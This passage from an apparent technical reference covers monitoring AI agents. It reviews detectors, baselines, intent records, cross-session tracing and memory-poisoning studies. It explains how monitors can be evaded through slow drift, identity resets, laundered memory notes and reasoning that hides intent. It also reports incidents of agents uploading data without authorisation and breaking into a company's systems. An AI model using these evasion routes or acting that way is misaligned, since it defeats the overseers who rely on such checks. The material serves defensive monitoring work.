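A monitor may have to work without the contents of tool calls, for example because they include patients' records. Zavrak measured how much this weakens monitoring on RAS-Eval, a collection of recorded agent sessions covering 80 tasks such as managing a calendar or searching files. The collection contains 605 normal sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker had altered the tools' inputs, their responses, or both.

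One set of detectors used only metadata: the tool's name, a numerical code for its arguments and the length of its response. Another converted the text of the arguments and responses into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. These detectors learned from labelled attacks as well as normal sessions, so they are not strictly baselines, but they show which features are informative.

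| Detector | AUROC with no shared tasks | AUROC with a random split |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, metadata | 0.640 | 0.898 |
| Neural network, content | 0.891 | 0.992 |
| XGBoost, content | 0.975 | Not reported |

XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, did better than all the neural networks Zavrak tried on this collection, including those designed to use the links between calls. The embeddings therefore seem to matter more than the type of model.

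The two columns differ in how Zavrak divided the sessions into training and test sets. A random split puts sessions from the same task in both sets. A detector can then learn which tools each task uses and recognise the task instead of the attack. Keeping all of a task's sessions in one set prevents this, and the metadata score drops 26 percentage points. An operator who buys a detector should ask which kind of split produced the advertised score.

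Metadata sometimes works better. Abbasi and colleagues' detector reached an AUROC of 0.879 on AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic traces, without reading arguments or responses. It used tool names and features such as the length of the run, the variety of tools and the share of calls that write data. Unlike in Zavrak's test, keeping tasks separate made little difference. The results probably differ because the attacks in RAS-Eval mainly replace the contents of calls, while a hijacked agent in AgentDrift takes different actions. The invoice run is closer to RAS-Eval, because the agent makes the usual calls and only the account number is wrong.

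The high content scores have another possible explanation. The normal sessions in RAS-Eval come from eight language models, but all the attacked sessions come from just one, glm-4-flash. A detector could score well by recognising how that model writes. Suppose one in eight normal sessions came from glm-4-flash. If a detector flagged every session from that model and no others, its true-positive rate would be 100 per cent and its false-positive rate 12.5 per cent. Its AUROC would be:

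$$\frac{1 + (1 - 0.125)}{2} \approx 0.94$$

This score is higher than the neural network's score on content, and the detector would have learned nothing about attacks. The score would be even higher with fewer normal sessions from glm-4-flash. Zavrak reports that glm-4-flash had too few normal sessions for a test on that model alone.

Zavrak checked whether metadata could identify the model and found that it could not (AUROC 0.41). Zavrak did not run the same check on content, and acknowledges that the detector may have relied on the model's style. If it did, it would raise false alarms if a company switched its honest agents to glm-4-flash, and might miss attacks on agents that use other models. The scores of 0.89 and 0.975 are therefore upper estimates of how well these detectors recognise attacks. On ATBench, a different collection with shorter sessions, the best detector reached only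 0.784.

Small changes were also hard to detect. In one test, the neural network caught 87 per cent of attacks that altered both inputs and responses, but only 37 per cent of the 57 that altered inputs alone. Changing one identifier barely moves the embedding of a whole set of arguments. The same applies to a different account number in an otherwise ordinary payment, so checking the account against the register is better than relying on a general measure of similarity.

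### A detector that had seen little normal work

Zavrak also cites a false-positive rate of 66.7 per cent on normal OpenTelemetry traces and lists the detector as a collection of decision trees. However, the detector in the original study, *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (Del Rosario, 2025), was an 8-billion-parameter language model. Del Rosario further trained it on security data and asked it to label 30 traces as benign, suspicious or malicious.

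| Actual type | Labelled malicious | Labelled suspicious | Labelled benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 malicious traces | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| 15 benign traces | 10 | 5 | 0 |

The 66.7 per cent figure counts only the 10 benign traces labelled malicious. With so few traces, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 38 to 88 per cent. The figure also understates the problem, because the model didn't label any trace benign, so it flagged every trace if "suspicious" counts as a flag. Ranking the traces by the three labels gives an AUROC of about 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

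Del Rosario attributes this to the training data, about 90 per cent of which concerned attacks. The model had apparently learned to treat any sequence of several steps as dangerous. When a workflow queried a database, produced a report and emailed it, the model labelled it "data exfiltration". Telling the model that most company workflows are harmless, and giving an example, changed none of the overall results. The same model correctly answered 74 per cent of multiple-choice questions about security, so knowledge of attacks did not make up for the shortage of ordinary work in its training data.

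The model in the study never learned a baseline, so the results don't show that baselines produce many false alarms. If anything, they support collecting plenty of normal traces.

### What breaks a baseline

A new agent has no normal traces yet. Its developers can start with runs from testing, but test tasks may leave out much of what the agent will do in ordinary use. Abbasi and colleagues' detectors failed to carry over from one collection to another, which suggests that another agent's history is a poor substitute unless the two agents do similar work with the same tools. Until the new agent has enough history, fixed rules and an auditor are safer, and the monitor should respond to a deviation from the baseline by asking the user about it rather than stopping the run.

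A baseline of 1,000 runs can still miss rare but legitimate tasks. A task that accounts for one run in 1,000 has a $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37 per cent, chance of being missing. Suppose the accounts agent has 50 such tasks, such as refunding a customer who paid twice or closing a supplier's account. On average, about 18 would be missing, and together they would make up 1.8 per cent of later runs. A detector that flags every unfamiliar task would then have a false-positive rate of at least 1.8 per cent, however well it had learned the rest.

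Flags are also less useful when more of the harmless work resembles an attack. Abbasi and colleagues kept hijacked traces at 2 per cent of the total and varied only the share of harmless traces that resembled attacks. One detector's precision ranged from 3.9 to 11.7 per cent. A test that uses only routine work as its normal data will therefore make a baseline look better than it is.

Updates can make familiar work look new. A new model may take a different route to the same result, and a new tool may have a name that the baseline has never seen. Abbasi and colleagues measure the second problem as tool coverage:

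$$\kappa = \frac{\text{calls to tools seen in training}}{\text{all calls}}$$

If the company replaces its payment tool, four of the six calls in the invoice run go to an unknown tool, and coverage is 2/6, or 33 per cent. In the researchers' tests, the ranking of detectors reversed when coverage fell below about 50 per cent, so the detector that performed best on familiar tools could be the wrong choice after an update. Detectors that relied on tool names were receiving inputs they had not been trained to handle, and randomly hiding some of the names during training largely removed the reversal. The thresholds the researchers set on the training data also stopped working well when the tools changed, so even a detector that still ranks runs correctly may flag far too many or too few.

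*Mining the Self-Rewriting System* (2026) describes software that adds, modifies and retires its own tools, roles and skills while producing the traces that a monitor is meant to learn from. Earlier research on changes in business processes mostly assumed a fixed set of activities. The paper proposes a benchmark for the harder case, in which the set itself changes.

The most serious problem is bad behaviour that is already in the training data. TraceAegis learns from runs already known to be normal, which were easy for Liu and colleagues to obtain because they generated the runs themselves. A company usually has only its logs. If one run in 200 involved a payment without the required approval, there would be a more than 99 per cent chance of at least one such run in 1,000. The structural check accepts any unit that has appeared before, so a single bad run could be enough for it to accept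 that order of steps in future. The language model that merges the conditions drops those that appear in only a few runs, which may remove some bad examples but may also remove rare legitimate ones.

Bad behaviour can also become normal later if the baseline keeps updating. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) describes this weakness in network monitoring, where statistical baselines are good at detecting sudden changes but may lose sensitivity to those that persist. Suppose a monitor updates its average $b$ each day with that day's count $x$:

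$$b_{\text{new}} = 0.9\,b_{\text{old}} + 0.1\,x$$

In one example, a monitor raises an alert if the number of customer records an agent reads in a day is more than twice the previous average. The agent normally reads 100 records a day, but it is misconfigured and starts reading 1,000. The monitor raises an alert on each of the first six days. By the seventh, the average has risen to about 522, so the alerts stop although the agent still reads ten times as many records as it should.

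Operators can slow this down by leaving flagged runs out of the average until a person has cleared them. That doesn't help with behaviour that was present from the first day and never triggered a flag. To detect such behaviour, operators have to compare the agent's actions with something other than its own history, such as the task it was given.

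## Comparing actions with the assigned task

Comparing an agent's actions with its task requires knowing what authorised people asked the agent to do. The prompt, the text of the user's request, rarely contains all of this. The accounts agent's prompt gave a supplier, a month and a limit of 5,000 euros per invoice. It did not name a bank account, probably because the user did not expect the agent to have to choose one.

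### Assigned intent, inferred intent and the prompt

Assigned intent is the objective, limits and permissions that authorised people have given an agent, including any amendments. People can write it down before a run starts. Inferred intent is always a hypothesis, formed by an observer, about the outcome the agent's actions are working toward.

A prompt is only partial evidence of the assigned intent. It can leave out a restriction, as in the invoice example, or permit more than the user meant. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to read a file and follow its instructions. If an attacker has added instructions to the file, the prompt's literal wording authorises the attack.

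The research firm Forrester also distinguishes intent from the prompt. It defines agentic intent as "the relationship between an assigned objective, its constraints, and the action path" that an agent selects over time. Under this definition, an agent can complete its task and still violate policy at every step. Forrester separates the intent of the agent's maker, the deploying organisation, the user's role, the individual user and the agent itself. The first four together make up the assigned intent. Forrester treats the agent's own intent as the path it selected, which a monitor can observe.

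This definition covers the whole run but doesn't specify how to measure the relationship. Forrester also departs from it when discussing the OpenAI agents that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. Forrester writes that the intent was to satisfy the agents' objectives and not to hack a company. Here "intent" means the agents' aim, which is closer to inferred intent.

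In *AgenticOS*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define intent drift more narrowly, as a mismatch between an agent's manifest and its actual objective. The definition is part of their design for an operating system. Before an agent starts, it submits the manifest, a structured list of what it will need, and the system gives the agent no means of doing anything else. For example, an agent might declare that it will analyse data but contain code that scans the network.

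Checking an agent's actions against a fixed document is easier than checking them against a relationship. But the manifest is mainly required to list resources, such as input files, output targets, network addresses and tools, and it doesn't have to include the objective. A payment to a thief would use the same declared payment tool as a payment to the supplier. The design requires a person to confirm high-risk actions such as transferring funds, so the success of the invoice fraud would depend on whether that person noticed the wrong account number. Zhao and colleagues report no tests of the design.

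In this reference, intent drift means a growing mismatch between an agent's actions and its current assigned intent. This includes honest mistakes, such as continuing with the original task after the user has changed it.

### Keeping a record of the task

Intent tracking starts with a written record of the objective, limits and permissions. The table shows a possible record for the accounts agent. During the run, the user withdraws the third invoice because the goods arrived damaged, so the record now has a second version.

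| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Pay the supplier's March invoices | Pay the supplier's March invoices except invoice 3 |
| Limit | 5,000 euros per invoice | Unchanged |
| Permissions | Read the mailbox; pay accounts in the supplier register | Unchanged |
| Who may amend | The user for the objective; the finance manager for everything else | Unchanged |

The record also has to state who may amend it. The sender of the notice in the attachment is trying to change where the supplier's money goes but has no authority over the record, so the permissions stay as they were. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) separates the restrictions on a task from the identity and delegation that bind them to whoever is acting. A monitor needs both, because the system can't rely on a message that appears to come from the finance manager until it has verified the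 sender. AgenticOS would log who confirmed a high-risk action, what the confirmation covered and which version of the policy applied.

The monitor then checks each pending action against the current version of the task. Suppose it holds the first payment because the account ending in 9020 is not in the register. The user phones the supplier on a known number and learns that the notice is fraudulent. The agent switches to the registered account, ending in 4417, and the user withdraws invoice 3 after the second payment.

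| Pending action | Version in force | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pay invoice 1 to 9020 | 1 | Held, because the account is not in the register |
| Pay invoice 1 to 4417 | 1 | Allowed |
| Pay invoice 2 to 4417 | 1 | Allowed |
| Pay invoice 3 to 4417 | 2 | Refused, because the user has withdrawn it |
| Pay invoice 4 to 4417 | 2 | Allowed |

A monitor that kept only the original prompt would have let the agent pay invoice 3. The log should include the version number with each decision. Otherwise, if the agent had paid invoice 3 before the withdrawal, an investigator might later blame it for a payment that was proper at the time. If the payment service queues transfers, the monitor should also check again just before the money leaves.

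Finally, the monitor assesses what outcome the whole sequence of actions is leading to. Suppose the agent pays an 8,000-euro invoice in two parts of 4,000. Both payments go to the right account and stay below the limit, but together they pay an invoice that the agent had no authority to pay. A rule that adds up the payments for each invoice would catch this if someone had thought to write it. An auditor that assesses the outcome might catch it without such a rule. OpenAI's monitor for long runs, described in a later section, works this way.

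The monitor in *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* did better when it also had a profile of the agent's purpose and limits, which is some evidence that a written record helps. But current products don't make it easy to keep such a record up to date. Wang, Li and Tian found that most production systems let users widen an agent's permissions during a session, for example by clicking "always allow", but rarely prompt anyone to narrow them again.

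### Methods that check actions against the request

An early method, the Task Shield, gives each action a score for how much it helps the user. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, have a language model extract every instruction from each message in a run. Instructions from the user go into a set of tasks, $T_u$. For each instruction $e$ from the agent or a tool, the model gives a score $c(e,t)$ between 0 and 1 for how much $e$ contributes to each task $t$. The total is:

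$$C(e) = \sum_{t \in T_u} c(e,t)$$

For example, if a user asks for a meeting room, looking up which rooms are free scores high because it is a necessary step. If the total for a tool call is zero, the shield blocks the call and reminds the agent of the user's tasks.

Jia and colleagues tested the shield on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both agent and shield. Under the strongest of three attacks, the shield cut the share of successful attacks from 47.7 to 2.1 per cent and raised the share of user tasks the agent completed from 50.1 to 69.8 per cent. In banking tasks, 6.3 per cent of attacks still succeeded. These results date from December 2024 and are now mainly of historical interest. Jia and colleagues acknowledged that attacks designed with the shield in mind might work better.

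The scoring method also has a weakness that a newer model would not necessarily fix. The program adds instructions to $T_u$ but never removes them. When the user withdraws invoice 3, the program keeps "pay the March invoices" in the set and adds "leave out invoice 3". A payment of invoice 3 might score 1 for the first task and 0 for the second, for a total of 1, so it passes. No score is negative, so a new instruction can never lower the total by itself. The shield would catch the payment only if the model took the withdrawal into account when scoring the first task. A payment of 6,000 euros that exceeds a limit could pass for the same reason, because it also contributes to paying the invoices.

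AlignmentCheck, the LlamaFirewall auditor described earlier, leaves the whole judgement to a language model. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on 600 simulated smartphone tasks, half of them with planted instructions. AlignmentCheck caught over 80 per cent of the attacks, with a false-positive rate below 4 per cent.

They also replayed recorded AgentDojo runs from ten models and counted an attack as prevented if AlignmentCheck flagged the run.

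| Safeguard | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| AlignmentCheck and PromptGuard 2 | 1.8% | 42.7% |

PromptGuard 2 is a small classifier that looks for typical wording of attacks. With AlignmentCheck, the share of completed tasks fell from 47.7 to 43.1 per cent, which means that it flagged almost 10 per cent of the harmless runs in which the agent had succeeded. Chennabasappa and colleagues call this loss minimal in one place, but the rate of false alarms is more than twice the highest in their own test and would produce a great many in ordinary use. The replay also can't show what an agent would have done after an intervention. AlignmentCheck also added considerable delay, and the paper describes it as experimental.

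*Agent-Sentry* (2026) uses a language model only for cases that simpler checks don't resolve. It first records where each value in a tool call came from and classifies the call as allowed, blocked or ambiguous. An ambiguous call can still pass if its values are on an approved list and come from trusted sources. Otherwise, a language model compares the action with the user's stated intent.

This design suits the invoice run because the account number is suspicious only because of its source. Wang, Li and Tian say Agent-Sentry detects over 90 per cent of attacks but give no false-positive rate, so the figure doesn't show how useful the system would be in practice.

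*AgentGuardian* (2026) learns policies from the agent's behaviour. They cover acceptable inputs, attributes of each call and the permitted order of tools, and they can later expand to include new inputs and paths. It compares an action with the agent's past behaviour, although Wang, Li and Tian group it with methods that check intent. It therefore has the same weaknesses as a behavioural baseline and doesn't replace a record of the task.

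### When the user changes the task

Agents themselves have trouble keeping up with changes to their tasks. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, built a benchmark called IntentFlux to measure this. They took tasks with known methods of grading, such as programming, mathematics and database queries, and turned them into conversations in which a simulated user gradually changes the request. If $G_t$ is the set of goals after $t$ changes, the user can add a goal $g$, delete it or replace it with $g'$:

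$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Add:} \quad & G_{t+1} = G_t \cup \{g\} \\
\text{Delete:} \quad & G_{t+1} = G_t \setminus \{g\} \\
\text{Replace:} \quad & G_{t+1} = (G_t \setminus \{g\}) \cup \{g'\}
\end{aligned}
$$

Withdrawing invoice 3 requires a deletion, but the Task Shield can only make additions. IntentFlux always ends with the same goals as the original task, so the original grading still applies. It includes a withdrawn constraint in the test only if obeying that constraint would change the grade.

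The researchers first tested Gemini 3.5 Flash on 627 tasks at three levels of difficulty. From the easiest level to the hardest, the average number of replaced values rose from 0.95 to 2.24, the average number of withdrawn constraints rose from 0.61 to 2.50, and the mean score fell from 0.476 to 0.384. The conversations also grew from about 13 to 37 turns, which might have caused the decline by itself. To check this, they used a separate set of 125 tasks and gave the model the complete task at the start, followed by turns that changed nothing. The model scored 0.734, compared with 0.778 for a single message and 0.469 for a conversation of the same length with changes, so length explains only a small part of the loss.

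The problem affected eight models. On the same 125 tasks, they fully solved 58 to 64 per cent when given the final task directly, but only 18 to 26 per cent after the hardest conversations.

These scores measure how well agents keep track of what the user wants, not whether they are malicious. The conversations contain no attacker, and a model gains nothing by obeying an old instruction. When the user replaced a value in a function-calling task, a common mistake was to put the new value in the wrong place, which shows confusion rather than disobedience. A low score also doesn't prove that old instructions caused the error, because a model can lose track of a current goal too. In the invoice example, a monitor should block payment of the withdrawn invoice whatever the cause, but the operator should first respond by reminding the agent of the current task.

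The evidence is weaker for agents that act through tools. In function-calling tasks, the score rose slightly with difficulty, from 0.657 to 0.705. In a separate simulation of deliveries and bookings, changes to the task lowered partial scores by 0.103 but left the share of fully completed tasks unchanged. When the simulated user repeated the final request at the end, the loss in partial scores disappeared. Restating the current task to an agent before an important action therefore makes sense and takes little effort.

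The researchers also built StateForge, which automates part of this. After each message from the user, a language model updates a list of current goals, gives it to the agent, and removes conclusions that depended on a withdrawn goal. For example, if the accounts agent had calculated a total for all four invoices and the user then withdrew one, the model should remove that total. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-122B on the 125 tasks at medium difficulty.

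| What the model received | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Final task in a single message | 0.778 |
| Conversation and a correct list of final goals | 0.549 |
| Conversation and StateForge's list | 0.467 |
| Conversation compressed by OpenHarness | 0.392 |
| Conversation alone | 0.367 |
| Conversation summarised by Deep Agents | 0.354 |

StateForge's improvement from 0.367 to 0.467 and the earlier fall from 0.476 to 0.384 come from different models and sets of tasks, so the improvement doesn't cancel out the fall. On the 125 tasks, StateForge recovered about a quarter of the difference in score between the conversation and the single message. Even a correct list recovered less than half, so the old instructions seem to lower scores as long as they remain in the conversation.

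It is also unclear why StateForge helped. The researchers found no statistically clear difference between it and simpler recaps that used as many model calls and tokens. An operator could reasonably start with a simple recap. For a monitor, though, a record that authorised people amend directly is safer than a list that a model infers from the conversation, because the model could make the same mistakes as the agent.

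### Few products use these methods

Wang, Li and Tian surveyed how people take part in securing agents, covering 59 academic papers, 21 production systems and 26 security plugins available by April 2026. They call a method intent anchoring if it checks the agent against the user's ordinary request or past behaviour and requires no extra action from the user. They found intent anchoring in five papers and in no production system or plugin.

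| Mechanism | Papers (of 59) | Production systems (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on files, tools or networks | 4 | 16 |
| Approval of actions during a run | 5 | 15 |
| Written policies | 13 | 14 |
| Trust labels on data or tools | 8 | 0 |
| Intent anchoring | 5 | 0 |

The coding method affects how reliable these numbers are. A system counted toward a category if it had at least one such mechanism, and a paper could count toward several categories. Two of the researchers independently coded a random 20 per cent of the papers and systems and then agreed on the five categories. One of them coded the rest, and another made spot checks. They don't report how often the coders agreed. For production systems, they relied on public sources such as documentation and incident reports, so they could have missed checks that companies don't disclose.

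The category is also narrow. Its five methods are the Task Shield, Agent-Sentry, AgentGuardian, one that derives rules from the user's request, and one that repeats a run with the request hidden and compares the results. In an earlier survey by some of the same researchers, 15 of 41 defences relied on a language model to judge whether actions matched the user's intent. The count of five therefore understates academic interest in comparing actions with intent.

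The survey's count of zero production systems is now out of date, or at least debatable. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code, which became the default on most plans after the survey's cut-off, is meant to block actions that exceed the agent's authority, which comes close to intent anchoring. Meta uses LlamaFirewall in production, but this doesn't show that Meta relies on its AlignmentCheck component, which is still experimental.

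Wang, Li and Tian say the survey supports their view that human participation is indispensable. They argue that no model can recover a preference the user never expressed, and that an attacker who can mislead the agent may also be able to mislead its judge. The first argument is convincing for cases like the invoice run, where a judge can't deduce from the prompt which account the company approved. But it is a better argument for asking people for missing information than for having them approve every action. Wang, Li and Tian themselves warn of approval fatigue, and Claude Code's users accept nearly every permission prompt they see.

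Two possible reasons have been offered for why companies had not adopted intent anchoring. Users may see no value in a safeguard they never notice, and they may struggle to understand why an agent has refused something they just asked for. Neither explanation has been tested. The false-positive rates in the previous sections suggest a third explanation, that the methods stopped too much legitimate work.

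### Whether anyone can observe intent

The same actions can serve different goals, which is a reason to doubt that a monitor can identify intent at all. *AgentSpy* describes a case that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, in which an agent uploaded data to a public website without authorisation. The agent already had the correct data and uploaded it only to get a web address that its browser tool could cite, although the upload looked like theft. In another case, agents that were supposed to use only local files passed a spreadsheet through a public file-hosting service because a fault prevented them from reading each other's files.

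Bayes' rule shows how much an observer can learn from actions. Let $g_1$ be the explanation that the accounts agent carelessly believed the notice, and $g_2$ the explanation that it was trying to divert the money. After observing the actions $a$, the odds between them are:

$$\frac{P(g_1 \mid a)}{P(g_2 \mid a)} = \frac{P(g_1)}{P(g_2)} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid g_1)}{P(a \mid g_2)}$$

If both explanations make the four payments equally likely, the last fraction is 1 and the payments don't help distinguish them. But carelessness would become much less plausible if the agent had also looked up the supplier, found the account ending in 4417 and then deleted that entry from the register.

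Zhao and colleagues make a more general version of the objection, pointing out that no procedure can determine the true intent of arbitrary code in finite time. They relate this to the halting problem, a classic proof that no general method can answer some questions about programs. No detector can therefore be perfect for every possible program, but a monitor can still reach a well-supported conclusion about one recorded run, just as an accountant can identify a false invoice without a general theory of fraud. They propose restricting what an agent can do, so that it can't easily affect anything outside the system in pursuit of an undeclared goal.

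The objection is much weaker against checks based on assigned intent. A payment to an account outside the register and an unauthorised upload both exceed the agent's permissions under either explanation. The monitor can stop these actions without knowing why the agent attempted them. The explanation matters afterwards, when the operator decides whether to correct an instruction, repair a tool or investigate an attack. A monitor should therefore report a breach of the record as a finding and the agent's supposed goal as an interpretation, with the evidence for each.

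### Reasoning as evidence of intent

A model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it produces before it acts or answers, can help to choose between explanations. If the accounts agent wrote "the supplier has changed banks, so I will use the new account", this would support the view that it had believed the notice. Forrester calls the reasoning trace the new stack trace, after the list of active function calls that programmers use to find the cause of a crash. This comparison is too generous, because the software that runs a program generates the stack trace, whereas the model under investigation writes its own reasoning, which may be incomplete or misleading.

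An admission is therefore much stronger evidence than its absence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dishonest agent reveals its aim in its reasoning 40 per cent of the time and an honest agent never appears to do so. An admission would settle the matter. If an investigator starts with even odds and finds no admission, the chance that the agent is dishonest falls only to:

$$\frac{0.6}{0.6 + 1} = 37.5\%$$

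If dishonest agents revealed their aim only 10 per cent of the time, the figure would be about 47 per cent, and clean reasoning would provide almost no reassurance. So it matters how monitorable a model is, meaning how well an observer can detect misbehaviour from its reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, as less monitorable. Operators who use it should therefore rely more on tool calls and system-level records.

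Training can also make a model's reasoning less informative. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for desirable results, which makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward. If the reward depends on the reasoning text, the model may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts while still misbehaving. OpenAI has observed this in its own research, and its policy is not to grade chains of thought directly during such training.

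The policy has proved hard to follow. OpenAI used a new automated system to discover that it had accidentally graded reasoning in some training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability, but it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. A company that trains its own agents could make the same mistake if its auditor reads their reasoning and the company rewards the runs the auditor approves. It can avoid this by using the auditor's verdicts to find and investigate problems, but not to set the reward.

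## Following a task across sessions and agents

A record of the task is useful only if the monitor can tell which actions belong to that task. When a session ends, the next one usually starts with an empty context (the text the model can read while it works). The instruction, its amendments and the reasons for earlier actions are lost unless the software has saved them elsewhere. The monitor often can't identify the agent from one session to the next either, because the next session may have a new identifier, use a different model or share a login with other agents.

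Suppose the supplier sends the withdrawn third invoice again in April. The new session has no record of the withdrawal, so the agent may pay the invoice along with the others. A monitor that looks only at April will find nothing wrong, because the amount is below the limit and the money goes to the right account.

### How a mistake outlasts its session

Many agents have a memory, a store of notes that they can search in later sessions. Memory restores some of the information lost between sessions, but it can also preserve a mistake. Suppose nobody noticed the fraud in March, and the agent saved the note "supplier's current account ends in 9020" after paying the four invoices. In April, the user starts a new session and tells the agent to pay that month's invoices. The agent searches its memory for the supplier's bank details, finds the note and pays the thief again.

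The April trace looks less suspicious than the March one. It contains no attachment with new bank details, and an inspector who traces the account number back will arrive at the agent's own note. If the behavioural baseline includes the March payments, the account will also no longer register as new.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) calls this loss of origin "laundering". When an agent summarises a web page in its own words, the summary reads like any other note and may not link to the page. A check of the note's content then finds nothing wrong. *The Price of Safety* (2026) adds that memory systems rank notes by similarity to the search, without checking whether the source is trustworthy, so a convincing false note can rank as high as a genuine one.

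The rule that compares each payment with the supplier register would still stop the April payments, because it doesn't depend on the agent's memory. But a company keeps such a register for only a few kinds of fact. If the note said that the finance manager had approved a higher limit, the monitor would need to trace that claim to its source.

### Records that connect the sessions

Four records make it possible to follow a task beyond one session or one agent.

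| Record | What it connects | Use in the April run |
|---|---|---|
| Stable identifiers for the agent and the user | Sessions of the same agent or for the same person | Links the April payments to the March ones |
| Versioned intent record | Actions and the instructions in force at the time | Keeps invoice 3 withdrawn |
| Origin of each memory entry | A note and the material it came from | Leads from the note to the March attachment |
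| Delegation link | A parent agent and the sub-agent it gave work to | Shows who told a helper agent to pay |

The operator should issue the identifiers, keep them the same when the model changes, and record the model version separately. Chan and colleagues add that someone may have to combine an agent's logs with those of its successor. They also warned in 2024 that no methods existed for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent. An operator who wants to stop an agent may have to stop its sub-agents too, which requires knowing that they exist.

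A delegation link should include the limits on the task as well as the parent's name. If the accounts agent tells a helper to "pay these invoices" and leaves out the limit of 5,000 euros, a monitor that sees only the helper's session has no limit to check the payments against.

*MemLineage* (2026) describes a system that records where memory entries came from. It signs each entry cryptographically to identify the component that wrote it. It also keeps a graph of which entries a language model derived from which others, with an estimate of how much each source contributed. This is meant to prevent a note derived directly or indirectly from an untrusted source from authorising a sensitive action. In the invoice example, the graph would connect the note to the attachment, so the system could hold the April payments. Each operation adds less than a millisecond, far less than a language model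 call takes.

The signature alone would not have helped. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) explains that a signature proves that an authorised component wrote an entry, but not that the entry is true. The accounts agent had permission to write to its memory, so the note about account 9020 would carry a valid signature. In the paper's tests, a defence based on signatures and one that looks for unusual entries both failed when an attacker had taken over an authorised writer.

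The graph has a different weakness. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* objects that MemLineage never lets information from an untrusted source influence a sensitive action, even when the information is legitimate. If a supplier really does change banks, a person would need a way to confirm the change, and the system would need to treat that confirmation as a trusted source in its own right.

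### What a tracing interface shows

In OpenAI's tracing interface, a session contains one or more turns, and each turn is a cycle of work made up of spans. The interface groups the spans under the agent that performed them, with the root agent at the top and any sub-agents below it. In the recorded example described earlier, the root agent's requests to start its two sub-agents appear as tool calls, and each sub-agent has its own span that contains its model responses and tool calls.

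The delegation link is therefore visible within a session. It is also needed to total token use, because each agent's count leaves out its sub-agents. The root agent used 127,957 of the 252,468 tokens, so a monitor that read only the root agent's entries would miss the activity that used almost half the tokens.

To follow an agent across sessions, a developer lists all sessions with that agent's ID and exports their traces one session at a time. The list includes only sessions in which the agent was the root. If a purchasing agent sometimes uses an accounts agent as a sub-agent to make payments, the accounts agent's list will omit those sessions, and the developer will also have to search the purchasing agent's sessions.

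A shared agent ID also doesn't show that one session used the results of another. The March and April sessions would appear in the same list, but an investigator would still have to find account 9020 in the April memory search and then look for the session that wrote the note.

### Adding up weak signals

Once a monitor can recognise the same agent or user, it can add up signals that are too weak to matter in any one session. A standard method is the cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954:

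$$S_n = \max(0,\; S_{n-1} + x_n - k)$$

Here $x_n$ is the suspicion score of session $n$, and $k$ is an allowance for the suspicion that harmless sessions normally cause. The total $S_n$ starts at 0 and can't fall below it, so a long period of good behaviour can't offset later misbehaviour.

Suppose every session scores 0.3, the allowance is 0.1, and the alarm sounds when the total reaches 1.0. Each session then adds 0.2 to the total. The last column shows what happens if the agent gets a new identifier after every third session and the total restarts from 0.

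| Session | Score | Total with a stable identity | Total if identity is lost every three sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 1.0 (alarm) | 0.4 |
| 6 | 0.3 | – | 0.6 |

With a stable identity, the alarm sounds at the fifth session, even though no session reaches a single-session limit of 0.5. If the identity is lost every three sessions, the total never exceeds 0.6, so the alarm never sounds.

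Averaging the scores would not work, because the average stays at 0.3 whether there are five sessions or five hundred. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) makes the same argument for attacks spread over several messages and notes that some security products already add up risk scores for this reason.

The allowance $k$ has to be higher than the average score of harmless sessions. If harmless sessions average 0.15 and $k$ is 0.1, the total rises by 0.05 per session on average, and a harmless agent sets off the alarm after about 20 sessions. Raising $k$ to 0.2 prevents this, but the agent that scores 0.3 each time then isn't caught until the tenth session. Shared identities also cause false alarms. If five employees use one login and each has a single session that scores 0.3, the alarm sounds when $k$ is 0.1, even though no employee has had more than one unusual session.

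Researchers have so far applied the cumulative sum mostly within a single conversation or run. *SafeDream* (2026) applies it to successive turns of a conversation, and *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) to the steps of a run, where an agent can drift so slowly that every step stays close to expected behaviour. *SafeDream* cites a proof that the method detects a change with the shortest possible delay for a given false-alarm rate. The proof assumes that the scores are independent and that their distributions before and after the change are known. These assumptions will rarely hold when an operator follows an agent over months, and the operator also has to recognise the agent each time it returns.

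### Experiments on corrupted memory

*MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents with and without false entries in their memory. The agents completed between 91 and 97 per cent of the tasks correctly without the false entries, but when these were present, between 55 and 67 per cent of responses shifted toward the answer the attacker wanted. The study also tested several defences, including a filter for entries unlike the rest and a form of sanitisation that reduces the influence of suspicious entries. The table gives the share of responses that still shifted at three levels of attack.

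| Defence | All attacks | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Accuracy with clean memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty filter | 43.4% | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% | 94.0% |
| Sanitisation | 27.3% | 8.4% | 29.8% | 37.0% | 93.0% |

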